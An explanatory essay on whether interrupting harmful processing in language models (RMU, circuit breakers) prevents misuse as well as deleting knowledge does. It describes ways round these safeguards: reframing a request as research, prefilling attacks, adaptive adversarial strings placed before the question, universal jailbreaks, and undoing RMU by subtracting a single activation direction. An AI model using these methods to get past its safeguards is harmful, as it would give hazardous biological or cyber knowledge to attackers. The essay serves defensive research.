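# Whether interrupting harmful processing is enough to prevent misuse of language models

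## Interruption, deletion and what an attacker can reach

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the internet. Some of that text covers dangerous subjects, such as how to grow a pathogen or break into a power grid's computers. Developers have several ways to prevent a model from giving this material to someone planning an attack. One is *interruption*, which trains the model so that its processing breaks down when it turns to harmful material, though the underlying knowledge may remain in the model.

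Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a method of this kind, now known as RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning). An RMU-trained model answers questions about culturing yeast normally, but when asked about a dangerous virus it produces useless gibberish, such as half a phrase, a stray number or the word "The" repeated many times. The gibberish is weak evidence about what the model still has stored, because training can disrupt a model's answers without removing the knowledge behind them. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, ask whether methods like RMU remove hazardous knowledge or only "obfuscate" it, and researchers disagree about how much the difference matters.

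### Weights, activations and jailbreaks

A model consists mostly of *weights*, billions of numbers that are adjusted during training and then stay fixed while people use the model. For each piece of text, the model uses its weights to compute further numbers, layer by layer. Researchers call these numbers *activations* or *representations*.

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's weights with a database, where an administrator can find an entry and delete it. The weights have no separate entry for a subject such as anthrax, because whatever the model has learned about it is spread through numbers that also serve other subjects.

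Developers can change the weights of a finished model by *fine-tuning* it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen text. In *refusal training*, one use of fine-tuning, the model learns to decline harmful requests from examples paired with polite refusals. A *jailbreak* is a trick that gets the model to give the harmful answer anyway, and it can be as crude as giving a false reason for the request. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article from CTC at West Point, a counterterrorism research center at the US military academy, draws on a pilot study in which testers sent harmful requests to 27 models. Compliance rose from 17 to 42 percent when the testers changed the stated purpose from openly harmful to research and kept the technical content the same.

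Other jailbreaks need more technical skill. In a *prefilling* attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply ("Here is how to...") and lets the model continue. Automated attacks search for strings of characters, often meaningless to people, that make a harmful answer more likely.

### Refusal, interruption and deletion

*Refusal* happens at the start of an answer, when the model produces a coherent sentence declining to help. If that sentence appears, no harmful answer follows. But Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* that once an attacker gets past the refusal, the processing that leads to a harmful answer is as available as before.

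Interruption acts on a model's harmful processing. Zou and colleagues' method, representation rerouting (RR), trains a model so that its activations on harmful text turn away from their original direction, and the answer becomes incoherent. They call the result a "circuit breaker", after the switch that cuts the current when a wire overloads. The *trigger* for this breakdown is a condition that the model learned from examples, rather than a rule written by a programmer. It can fire while the model is processing the request, or not until partway through the answer.

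Interruption can end in a readable refusal instead of gibberish. Zou and colleagues also tried leaving the activations unchanged and reading them with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to tell harmful material from harmless. When the probe flagged any word of an answer as harmful, the system stopped and printed a refusal message. To the user this looks just like an ordinary refusal, but the model had already begun the harmful answer when the system cut it off.

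*Knowledge deletion* would leave the model with no harmful knowledge to produce. A model that had lost its knowledge of virology would usually respond to questions about viruses as models do on any subject they know little about, by guessing, giving a vague answer, or getting the details wrong in fluent English. Gibberish may be a useful safeguard, but it is a sign of something other than simple ignorance.

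*Suppression* is the general term for any method that keeps knowledge out of a model's behavior without removing it. Refusal and interruption are both forms of suppression. The literature uses these terms inconsistently, partly because some authors classify methods by aim and others by result. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, classify by aim, dividing methods into "removal-intended" and "suppression-intended", and count RMU as suppression. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, use "knowledge deletion" for methods that try to remove knowledge by changing the weights, but criticize those methods for often removing it only partly. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, classify by result, and add a category between suppression and true forgetting for methods that weaken the knowledge inside the model without eliminating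 it. This middle category matters because a method can suppress some of what a model knows and damage the rest.

### The retraining standard

How would anyone know that a deletion had worked? The usual standard is a comparison with a model that never saw the material. Take the full training data $D$ and the part of it, $F$, that the developer wants gone. Train a new model from scratch on everything except $F$. A deletion method succeeds if the model it produces is indistinguishable from that new one. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, state the approximate version like this:

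$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D \setminus F})\big) \le \tau$$

Here $\Theta'$ is the model after the deletion method and $\Theta_{D \setminus F}$ is the model retrained without $F$. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. The comparison is therefore between $\mathcal{L}(\Theta')$ and $\mathcal{L}(\Theta_{D \setminus F})$, the distributions of models that the two procedures might produce. $\mathrm{Dist}$ measures the gap between these distributions, in the models' weights or behavior, and $\tau$ is the largest gap that the developer will accept, which is zero for exact deletion.

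Retraining a large model is so expensive that developers can rarely make the comparison directly. The closest practical alternative is *data filtering*, in which the developer removes hazardous texts from the training data so that the model never learns from them.

Even a model that meets the full retraining standard, and so is free of the influence of certain texts, may still be able to help with a weapon. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data. The retrained model might still draw something very like Spiderman, because models generalize from the data that remains. Dangerous knowledge raises the same difficulty. A developer can leave out a particular paper on designing viruses, but nobody can list every text that contributes to a general understanding of how to make a toxic molecule.

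In the standard, $F$ is the *forget set* and the remaining data is the *retain set*. Interruption methods use these names more loosely, for the texts on which the method should disable the model and the texts on which it should leave the model unchanged. For biology, Li and colleagues built their forget set from research papers in the medical database PubMed. Their retain set was general text from Wikipedia, because a retain set too close to the hazardous subject tended to reteach the model the hazardous material. For their forget set, Zou and colleagues used harmful answers with the requests removed, because a model with refusal training would otherwise have declined the request, leaving no harmful processing for the method to work on.

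Under the retraining standard, the forget set is therefore a complete list of what must be removed, while for RMU or RR it is a sample from which the trigger must generalize to requests that no one thought to include. Li and colleagues deliberately relied on this generalization and did not assume that the method would have access to the questions they later used to test the model.

### Levels of access

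What an attacker can do to any of these defenses depends on how much of the model they can reach.

An attacker with *prompt access* can only send text and read the reply. People have this access when they type into a chatbot on a website, or when their software sends requests to a model on a company's servers. The company can watch the traffic, add filters, and close the attacker's account.

*Fine-tuning access* lets a customer train the model through the provider's own service without holding the model's files. An online shop might upload a few thousand of its customer-service conversations and get back a version of the model that writes in the shop's style. An attacker could upload harmful examples instead. The provider can still check the data or, as Li and colleagues propose, apply RMU after the customer's training and before anyone uses the result. OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning.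 According to its *Deprecations* page, it closed the service to organizations that hadn't used it before on May 7, 2026, and active existing customers will be unable to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027.

*Weight access* means having the model's files. Developers of *open-weight* models publish the files for anyone to download, so a hobbyist who runs a small Llama model on a laptop has weight access. So would a thief who stole the files of a closed model. The user's requests no longer pass through a provider, and no one can recall the files once they are out. Large models are harder to run. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published on July 27, 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. CTC at West Point calls this a barrier of logistics, which disappears as soon as someone with enough hardware decides to run the model.

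Weight access makes *tampering* possible. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for attacks that change a model's weights or activations rather than only its input text. An attacker who can tamper with a model can try to remove its safeguard directly, without having to find a prompt that gets around it. Fine-tuning access also allows some tampering, because the customer's data changes the weights even though the customer never sees them.

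Attackers also differ in how much they know about the defense. An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the particular defense. A standard automated attack adds a string of characters after the question, but RMU disrupts the model's activations as soon as hazardous content appears, so a string placed there comes too late. Łucki and colleagues therefore put their string before the question, to keep the model from recognizing the hazard. They used the weights to find such strings, but someone with only a chat window can also adapt, by learning what tends to set off the trigger and wording requests to avoid it. A defense may have withstood many standard attacks without being tested against an adaptive one. Zou and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for their probe, which they tested only against attackers who did not know it was there.

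### Two measures

Most of the evidence comes as one of two kinds of score.

WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a multiple-choice test that Li and colleagues built along with RMU. *Exploration Hacking* (2026), a study of whether models can resist their own training, reports that the test has 3,668 questions. Of these, 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 cybersecurity, and the rest chemistry. Experts wrote the questions to cover knowledge that is related to dangerous knowledge but not dangerous itself. For example, a question might cover a laboratory technique that someone would need before attempting anything worse. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent on average. Łucki and colleagues check which of the letters A, B, C and D a model makes most probable, instead of having it write an answer, because this catches knowledge that a refusal would hide. With this method,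 they found that RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 64.4 to 29.9 percent, while its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1.

Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, while a model with a high score may still be unable to use its knowledge. The inference from a low score is sensible for an ordinary model. For an interrupted model, it assumes that the low score reflects missing knowledge, which is the point in dispute. A model whose processing breaks down on every biology question will also score about 25 percent, whatever its weights contain.

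The other measure, *attack success rate*, is the share of harmful requests a model complies with under a given attack. Zou and colleagues took their requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, had a second language model judge the replies, and checked its judgments by hand. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with ordinary refusal training, complied with 12.4 percent of the requests when asked directly and 84.9 percent under prefilling.

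WMDP tests what a model can recall and attack success rate tests what it writes, so a model can score high on one and low on the other. Che and colleagues found that the same Llama model scored about 70 percent on WMDP's biology questions. It had the knowledge but mostly declined to give harmful answers until someone wrote the first few words of the answer for it. Neither score measures *uplift*, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to cause harm compared with what they could do without it. For example, a reply can count as a successful attack even if its chemistry is wrong.

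### The dispute

Zou and colleagues say that interruption removes a model's ability to produce harmful output, and on that view what remains in the weights hardly matters. Critics reply that a person who has the weights can undo the interruption, and that an adaptive attacker may get around it without changing them. Yoon and colleagues also object to the name "unlearning", which they would reserve for methods that aim to meet the retraining standard. RMU and circuit breakers do not aim to meet it.

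## The argument that interruption is enough

The case for interruption starts from what an attacker wants. Someone who plans to grow a pathogen needs instructions they can follow. If a model's answer collapses into gibberish, they have no instructions, whatever the weights contain. Step by step, the argument runs:

1. To misuse a model, a person must get a usable harmful output from it.
2. A reliable trigger prevents that output.
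3. So where the trigger is reliable, deleting the knowledge adds nothing to the prevention of misuse.

The argument combines work by different authors, and most of its first two steps come from Zou and colleagues. They compare three ways a developer can address misuse. Training a model to resist a particular jailbreak removes a vulnerability, and filtering incoming requests reduces the model's exposure to attack. The third approach, which is their own, aims to remove the hazard, by which they mean the model's "ability to produce harmful outputs".

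Zou and colleagues expect interruption to work against attacks that nobody has invented yet. There are many ways to trick a model into writing a recipe for a nerve agent, but they hold that the internal processing behind the recipe is the same whichever trick led to it. If so, a developer needs good examples of harmful outputs but not a list of possible attacks. Long answers also favor the defender, because the attacker has to avoid triggering an interruption at any point in the answer.

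This is a good reason to expect interruption to generalize better than training against known jailbreaks, but it assumes that harmful processing always resembles the training examples closely enough to trigger the interruption. Zou and colleagues tested part of that assumption by training separate models on single categories of harm. Protection against the other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the training examples, and training on a broad category such as illegal activities generalized better than training on a narrow one such as cybercrime. Zou and colleagues also limit their claims to single-turn conversations and to content that a model should not produce for anyone. A lot of biology falls outside that limit, since a vaccine researcher and an attacker may need the same answer.

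### Stored data and harmful use

Zou and colleagues do not say that deletion is pointless. Ren and colleagues come closer to step 3 by dividing methods into removal-intended and suppression-intended.

Most removal-intended methods use *gradient ascent*. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable, and gradient ascent makes the opposite adjustment on the forget set. Another removal-intended method, *task arithmetic*, fine-tunes a copy of the model on the unwanted material, records how the weights changed, and subtracts a multiple of that change from the original:

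$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 - \lambda(\theta_T - \theta_0)$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights, $\theta_T$ for the weights of the fine-tuned copy, and $\lambda$ for how strongly to subtract.

Methods meant to suppress harmful output can act at any point between the question and the answer. Some alter a forbidden question before the model processes it. RMU redirects the model's activations. Others block particular words as the model writes its answer, or train the model to reply "I don't know".

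Ren and colleagues write that filtering harmful knowledge "may only require output-level suppression", while compliance with data-protection law may demand strong guarantees of removal. If a company trained a model on a patient's medical record without her consent, she has a complaint even if no user ever sees any of it, because the company used the record and the model still carries its influence. Bogen and colleagues observe that if the problem is lack of consent, suppressing the model's outputs may not be a remedy. With facts about anthrax, the worry is what someone might do with them, and nobody has a comparable complaint about a model merely containing them.

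According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), researchers originally proposed unlearning to protect privacy and copyright, and later applied it to hazardous capabilities. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning, because a developer can at least identify the records to remove.

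Privacy law can sometimes accept suppression instead of erasure, though. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Google should hide certain search results about a person from users in the EU, but it didn't necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data. A company that has only suppressed data still shouldn't tell people that it has erased it.

Shankar and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Ren and colleagues. For each kind of threat, they list the weakest form of forgetting that would be a meaningful defense. Suppression is enough for copyrighted text, but protecting personal information requires weakening the knowledge inside the model to some degree. Hazardous knowledge requires true forgetting, which none of the methods they reviewed reliably achieves.

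Much of this disagreement arises because the two groups have different attackers in mind. Ren and colleagues defend suppression for a model under "expected usage conditions", which describes ordinary customers fairly well. Shankar and colleagues assume that people who want hazardous knowledge may have access to anything from a chat window to the model's weights. They accept that suppression can stop a casual attacker with prompt access, but say it can't stop a determined one who searches systematically for a way around it.

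### Harmless answers put to harmful use

Step 1 depends on what counts as a harmful output, though it looks almost true by definition. Bogen and colleagues imagine a user who already has a recipe for a toxic molecule and asks a model to explain the parts they don't understand. Another user might lack only one detail about a chemical reaction, and that detail is innocuous by itself. Neither answer would look dangerous to a reader who didn't know the user's plan.

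A defender of the argument can keep step 1 by counting any answer that helps an attacker as harmful. That makes step 2 much harder to satisfy, because the trigger would also have to fire on text that is useful to a chemistry student, which would make the model useless for chemistry homework.

Deletion has the same difficulty. Bogen and colleagues note that formulas for toxic molecules can follow from a high-school chemistry curriculum, so ruling them out by deletion would mean deleting high-school chemistry. Users can also supply missing knowledge in the prompt. The objection is serious for anyone who hopes to prevent all misuse by changing a model, but it gives no reason to prefer deletion to interruption.

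Interruption may have one advantage over removing the influence of hazardous text. If a model works out a dangerous procedure from ordinary chemistry, there may be no such text to target. A trigger could still interrupt the model while it does so, provided that the processing resembles the harmful examples from training.

### What "sufficient" means

No safeguard works every time, so a useful version of the argument needs a standard short of perfection. A safeguard is *sufficient* if it keeps the expected harm from misuse below a stated threshold, for a stated level of access. Expected harm is an average that accounts for both how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage it would do.

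Safety evaluators already work this way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends that developers first state what their safeguards must prevent, which attackers they have in mind and what they are assuming, and then judge whether the evidence is good enough. The principles do not cover security measures against theft of the model, so a developer could follow all of them and still have no protection against misuse by someone who has stolen the weights.

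With this definition, step 3 is the more modest claim that the developer does not need deletion to stay below the threshold. A trigger can be reliable enough and still fail occasionally, and deletion might reduce the remaining risk.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might argue for a claim of this kind. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In the paper's example, a hypothetical company offers an AI assistant through its own servers and accepts that the assistant would be dangerous without safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions another kind, the "inability" safety case, in which a developer argues that a model's capabilities pose no unacceptable risk even without safeguards. Successful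 deletion would help a developer make an inability case, but a developer that relies on interruption still has to argue that its safeguards are sufficient.

The company in the example hires a *red team*, people paid to attack the system as a real adversary would. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and the company records how long each member of the team takes to get them answered. It then feeds these times into a mathematical model of uplift. The risk in a given situation $A$ is

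$$R(A) = aD\int_0^\infty p_A(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

where $a$ is the expected number of attempts in a year and $D$ is the expected damage from a successful one. The function $f_T(t)$ describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and $p_A(t)$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time $t$. The uplift is the risk with the safeguarded assistant minus the risk with no assistant.

Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time:

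$$p_{\text{post}}\big(r/Q + E(r)\big) = p_{\text{pre}}(r/Q)$$

An attacker with an unprotected assistant makes $Q$ harmful requests a day, so $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days. Safeguards add $E(r)$ days of searching for ways around them. Suppose a project needs 200 answers and the attacker could use ten a day. Without safeguards, the project takes 20 days. If getting around the safeguards takes another 40 days, the attacker needs 60 days to reach the same chance of success, and anyone willing to spend only a month gives up before then.

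These equations have no term for what is stored in the weights. Clymer and colleagues do not include interruption among their example safeguards, which are mostly refusal training, filters and account bans, but their equations could represent it in the same way, by the time it adds to an attack. The equations express the defenders' view that a safeguard is sufficient if it delays attackers long enough, even if the weights still contain all the same knowledge.

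Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It assumes, for example, that an assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. They warn that a case like theirs is hard to make when a few requests could cause great harm, or when the harm could follow within days. A trigger that rarely fails may protect well against a project that needs 200 answers but poorly against one that needs a single answer.

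### What a small failure rate means

Suppose that a trigger misses 1 percent of attempts. That sounds reliable, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If $p$ is 1 percent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If $p$ is 0.1 percent, that chance falls to 9.5 percent, but making 1,000 attempts brings it back to 63 percent. So if the trigger is ten times more reliable, the attacker has to try about ten times as often. This might be a real obstacle on a company's servers, because the company may close the account before an attempt succeeds. On the attacker's own computer, another 900 attempts may require only some electricity.

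Repetition matters in practice too. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, a model with refusal training, 100 times each without a jailbreak. An automated judge looking for specific and convincing answers found at least one for half of the requests, but none when the model answered each request only once.

The defender's odds look much better when a project needs several answers. If an attacker needs five separate answers and each gets through 10 percent of the time, the probability of getting all five by asking each question once is $0.1^5$, or 0.001 percent. A model that answers one harmful request in ten might still be nearly useless for the project as a whole.

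However, the attacker can try each question more than once. With 20 tries per question, or at most 100 attempts in total, the chance of getting any particular answer at least once is 88 percent, and the chance of getting all five is 52 percent.

Retrying helps only if the attacker can tell a good answer from a bad one. With an interrupted model this is often easy, because gibberish is obvious. A model that lacks the knowledge may give 20 fluent answers that contradict one another, and a novice would have no way to choose between them. Deleting the knowledge might therefore have an advantage over interruption even against someone who can only type into a chat window.

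All of these figures assume independence, which Nguyen and colleagues caution may not hold when requests differ in difficulty or when attackers adapt. An average failure rate of 1 percent could mean either that every request gets through once in a hundred tries or that one request in a hundred always gets through and the others never do. In the second case, repeating a blocked request never works, and the developer's safety depends on which requests get through.

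### One bypass for every question

The more dangerous failure of independence is a *universal jailbreak*. Clymer and colleagues define it as a simple procedure that turns any question into an input that gets the answer an unprotected model would have given. An attacker who has one can get all five answers, so a 10 percent chance of finding one means at least a 10 percent chance of getting all five. That is 10,000 times the chance from one pass of independent attempts.

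Interruption could be especially exposed to this kind of failure because the same training produces the trigger for many subjects. A way of wording requests that keeps the trigger from firing on one harmful subject may well keep it from firing on others. Zou and colleagues reply that a trigger tied to the harmful processing itself should leave no such wording to find. Only testing can settle whether it does. Results vary widely among current commercial models, whatever safeguards they use. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimated that a universal jailbreak cost about $58 to find for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and they found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

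A universal jailbreak can also help many attackers at once, since the person who finds it can post it online. Clymer and colleagues simulated this by letting all the safeguards in their example fail at the same time. With their illustrative numbers, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attackers still needed time to carry out their projects. A company that fixed the problem or restricted access within one month would stay below the threshold. This is a strong argument for interruption in a hosted model, where a trigger only has to work until the company can respond. The developer of an open-weight model can't fix or restrict copies that people have already downloaded.

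### What deletion could add

Weight access also changes the time term in the uplift model, $E(r)$. For a chatbot user, $E(r)$ may grow with every new question. For someone who holds the weights, it may be little more than the time needed to disable the trigger once, because later answers take no extra time. If disabling the trigger takes an afternoon, interruption adds an afternoon to a project that might last months.

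Deletion could make such an attacker's work harder, since they would have to teach the model the missing material. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) report in *DETER* that attackers can rapidly undo unlearning applied to a finished model, while data filtering is more resistant to fine-tuning. In their experiment on medical knowledge, they combined filtering with gradient ascent during the original training to suppress that knowledge. A one-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone. The combination gave the best protection in this experiment, so a developer need not choose between deletion and suppression.

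A developer with a finished model has fewer options. Ren and colleagues review evidence that gradient ascent, which is meant to delete knowledge, often works like suppression when developers apply it after training. In one experiment they describe, researchers placed a question about "forgotten" material next to an ordinary question, and the model failed to answer the ordinary one too. A model that had only lost some facts should still have been able to answer it, so the question about forgotten material seems to have triggered the failure. A developer who tries to delete knowledge from a finished model, rather than interrupt its use, may therefore end up only interrupting it in another way.

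The three-step argument is valid if "reliable" means sufficient for the same threshold and the same level of access in every step. But the second step is true only of triggers that are in fact reliable, and reasoning about what attackers need can't show that a particular trigger is reliable. That has to be tested, and the results may differ between a chatbot on a company's servers and the same model on an attacker's computer.

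## What examination of activations shows

Anyone with a model's weights can record its activations on a harmful text before and after training, find the layer where the two versions diverge, and try undoing the difference to see what behavior returns. This gives more direct evidence about a trigger than the model's gibberish output does.

### How training builds the trigger

At each layer, the activations for one *token* (a word or part of a word) form a *vector*, a list of several thousand numbers that can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. RMU and RR both change the vectors for harmful text and leave the others unchanged.

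RMU moves them all toward the same place. Before training, the developer draws a random vector $u$ of length 1 and chooses a large number $c$. Training then minimizes a quantity that Ren and colleagues write as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|h(x_f) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|h(x_r) - h_0(x_r)\big\|^2$$

Here $h$ is the activations of the model in training at one chosen layer, and $h_0$ is those of the original model at the same layer. The texts $x_f$ come from the forget set and $x_r$ from the retain set, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over texts, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. The first term shrinks as activations on harmful text approach $c\,u$, and the second grows as activations on ordinary text move away from their original values.

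Suppose each activation had two numbers instead of thousands. The activation for a harmful sentence starts at $(3,4)$, and the target $c\,u$ is $(20,0)$. The squared distance between them is $(3-20)^2 + (4-0)^2 = 305$, and training changes the weights to reduce it. As the activation moves to the target, its direction changes and its length grows from 5 to 20.

RR has no destination. It only turns the arrow away from where it used to point, which it measures with *cosine similarity*. This is 1 for two arrows that point the same way, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The loss on harmful text is

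$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RR}} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{h(x_f)\cdot h_0(x_f)}{\|h(x_f)\|\,\|h_0(x_f)\|}\right)$$

If the activation moves from $(3,4)$ to $(4,3)$, the loss is $(12+12)/25 = 0.96$ because its direction has barely changed. At $(-4,3)$, the loss is $(-12+12)/25 = 0$ because the new activation is at right angles to the original. Turning further, to $(-3,-4)$, doesn't reduce the loss, since it can't go below zero. The activation's length doesn't affect the loss, so $(-40,30)$ also gives 0.

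RR adds a retain term much like RMU's. Zou and colleagues put almost all the weight on the rerouting term at first, then gradually shifted it to the retain term until the two were weighted equally at the last of 150 training steps. They applied the loss at layers 10 and 20, and the procedure took 20 minutes on one GPU. They also tried RMU's loss in the same setup. On Llama-3-8B, training did not converge. On Mistral-7B, RMU's loss gave a lower average attack success rate than RR (2.8 percent against 7.0) but reduced the model's score on a conversation test more, to 7.1 out of 10 against 7.5 for RR. They preferred RR because it better balanced resistance to attacks with conversational ability.

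Neither formula contains a detector, so the trigger is a difference between texts that the model learns to compute. The same weights have to move the activations of some texts and leave those of others in place, and a model can do both only if it computes something that differs between the two groups.

The loss formulas contain no facts about viruses, so both losses can reach their minimum while everything the model knew stays in its weights, as long as training redirects the activations at the chosen layer. RR freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Ren and colleagues point out that a method that freezes the original model this way can't truly erase what it learned. RMU does change the original weights, so it might destroy some knowledge.

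### Inside a model trained with RMU

Li and colleagues developed RMU on Zephyr-7B, a small model. On hazardous prompts, the activation vectors of the original and RMU-trained versions match closely until layer 8, where they suddenly diverge and the RMU version's become much longer. RMU's loss acts on the activations that enter this layer. When the text is hazardous, the RMU version seems to add a large, meaningless vector at this point, so every later layer receives corrupted activations. It seems to do very little on other text.

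If that is the whole story, removing the junk should restore the model. Averaging the difference between the two versions' activations over a set of hazardous prompts gives an estimate $\hat{u}$ of the junk direction, scaled to length 1. One can then subtract whatever part of each activation lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat{u})\,\hat{u}$$

With $\hat{u} = (1,0)$, an activation of $(20,4)$ becomes $(0,4)$. In two dimensions, this also removes the 3 that the original activation had in the first position, but with thousands of dimensions the loss is usually small.

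The treated model again writes coherent English about hazardous subjects. It regains about 71 percent of the points it lost to RMU on WMDP's biology questions and about 45 percent of those it lost on the cybersecurity questions. If its biology score had fallen from 64.4 to 29.9 percent, as Łucki and colleagues measured, this recovery would bring it back to about 54 percent. The recovered knowledge must still have been in the weights, because subtracting one direction can't add knowledge of virology to a model.

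RMU therefore seems to have a shallow part, the junk that a single subtraction removes, and a deeper part, whatever still keeps the score down afterwards. When asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to the drug oseltamivir, the original model named one, while the RMU model wrote "The" followed by blank lines. With the junk removed, the RMU model replied in a fluent sentence that no such mutation was known, which is how a model answers when it doesn't know something.

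Damage to individual neurons could explain the deeper part of the loss. RMU's training changed what certain neurons add to the activations, but not what makes those neurons respond. A neuron that used to contribute useful information about viruses may now contribute junk, and removing the junk doesn't restore the information. Preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive. The subtraction may also have left some of the disruption in place, in which case a better repair would recover more. The missing 29 percent in biology is therefore better read as an upper limit on the damage to this model's knowledge, which may be smaller.

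Li and colleagues had reached a different conclusion with probes. They trained a linear probe, the simplest kind, on half of the WMDP questions to pick the right answer from the model's activations, then tested it on the other half. At every layer, the probe did only slightly better than guessing. They took this as a sign that their method does more than hide the information superficially.

But a probe reads only activations, and a model can hold knowledge in its weights without retrieving it. If the junk at layer 8 prevents later layers from looking up the answer, the answer never appears in the activations, so a probe cannot detect it. The recovery after subtraction suggests that this is much of what happened in Zephyr-7B.

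### When a circuit breaker fires

Zou and colleagues similarly compared the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with and without circuit breakers, token by token, after giving it the opening words of an answer about making methamphetamine. At layer 5, the two versions' activations stayed similar. From layer 10, the first layer where they had applied RR's loss, the cosine similarity fell sharply while the model was still processing the supplied opening, before it generated any text. The activations often grew much longer as well, although RR's loss doesn't depend on their length.

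Zou and colleagues also tried disguising the drug's name from Mistral-7B by putting hyphens between its letters. This time the opening didn't set off the trigger. The model began to answer, then the activations in its later layers grew suddenly and the text turned into nonsense. The researchers describe this late break as common under attack.

The trigger can therefore miss a disguised word and still respond to the answer that follows, which supports their argument that long answers favor the defender. But a model might finish a very short answer before the trigger fires.

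Zou and colleagues suggest that a probe could also watch for this sudden change and stop the model.

The plots cover a handful of prompts, so they are good evidence of how the mechanism works but not of how often it works. They also don't show what the model still knows, because the activations would diverge just as sharply at layer 10 in a model that had kept every fact about methamphetamine.

### Forget-set words as backdoor triggers

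In computer security, a *backdoor* is a hidden response that an attacker plants in a model by tampering with its training data. The model behaves normally until a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase, appears in its input. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, argue that unlearning plants a backdoor by accident. The forget set takes the place of the poisoned data, and the words that are typical of it become the triggers. After training, the model should behave like this:

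$$f(z_r) = z_r^{\text{ref}}, \qquad f(z_f) = \Omega\big(z_f^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

On retain text, the activations $z_r$ match those of the original (reference) model. On forget text, a function $\Omega$ replaces the reference activations with the planted response, which for RMU is the vector $c\,u$. The hazardous text itself triggers this response, without the added trigger that an ordinary attacker uses.

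If this account is right, a forget-set word should disturb the model even in a harmless question. When Dang and colleagues replaced one of the wrong answer options in general-knowledge questions with "SARS-CoV-2", RMU models did become less accurate. Their accuracy tended to fall further as $c$ increased, as expected if the word was triggering a push of size $c$.

This is strong evidence for a trigger, and it suggests that the trigger responds partly to vocabulary, not only to harmful meaning. The test can't by itself establish Dang and colleagues' further conclusion that unlearning methods "hide rather than erase" knowledge, because a model that had lost its knowledge of virology and also acquired a trigger would fail on the same word.

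They also argue that RMU has more in common with gradient ascent, which raises the model's error on the forget set, than the two procedures suggest. Let $\ell(z)$ be the error when the activations are $z$, and add a small random disturbance $v$ with variance $\mu$ in each dimension. Averaged over many disturbances, the error becomes approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(z+v)\big] \approx \ell(z) + \frac{\mu}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$$

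where $H$ describes how the error curves around $z$, and $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$ adds up the curvature in every dimension. If the error curves upward in all directions, as at the bottom of a bowl, the last term is positive and the disturbance makes the error larger. So scrambling activations and raising the error can come to much the same thing.

The derivation assumes small disturbances that average to zero. RMU's disturbance is large and always in the same direction, so the derivation suggests that the methods are related but doesn't prove that they are equivalent.

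### The signal left by methods meant to delete

Experiments on gradient ascent point to the same resemblance. Ren and colleagues review one that used TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. Because the authors are fictional, researchers can choose which ones a model learns about. The experiment compared the model's activations on three groups of authors: those the model had learned about and then unlearned, those it had learned about and kept, and those it had never seen.

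All the authors came from the same source, so the model's activations for them should be similar before unlearning. After unlearning, activations for the kept and never-seen authors stayed close together, while those for the forgotten authors formed a cluster far from both. If unlearning had worked as deletion, the forgotten authors should have resembled the never-seen ones, but the activations still distinguished them from all the others. Methods that scored better at unlearning also tended to separate the clusters more.

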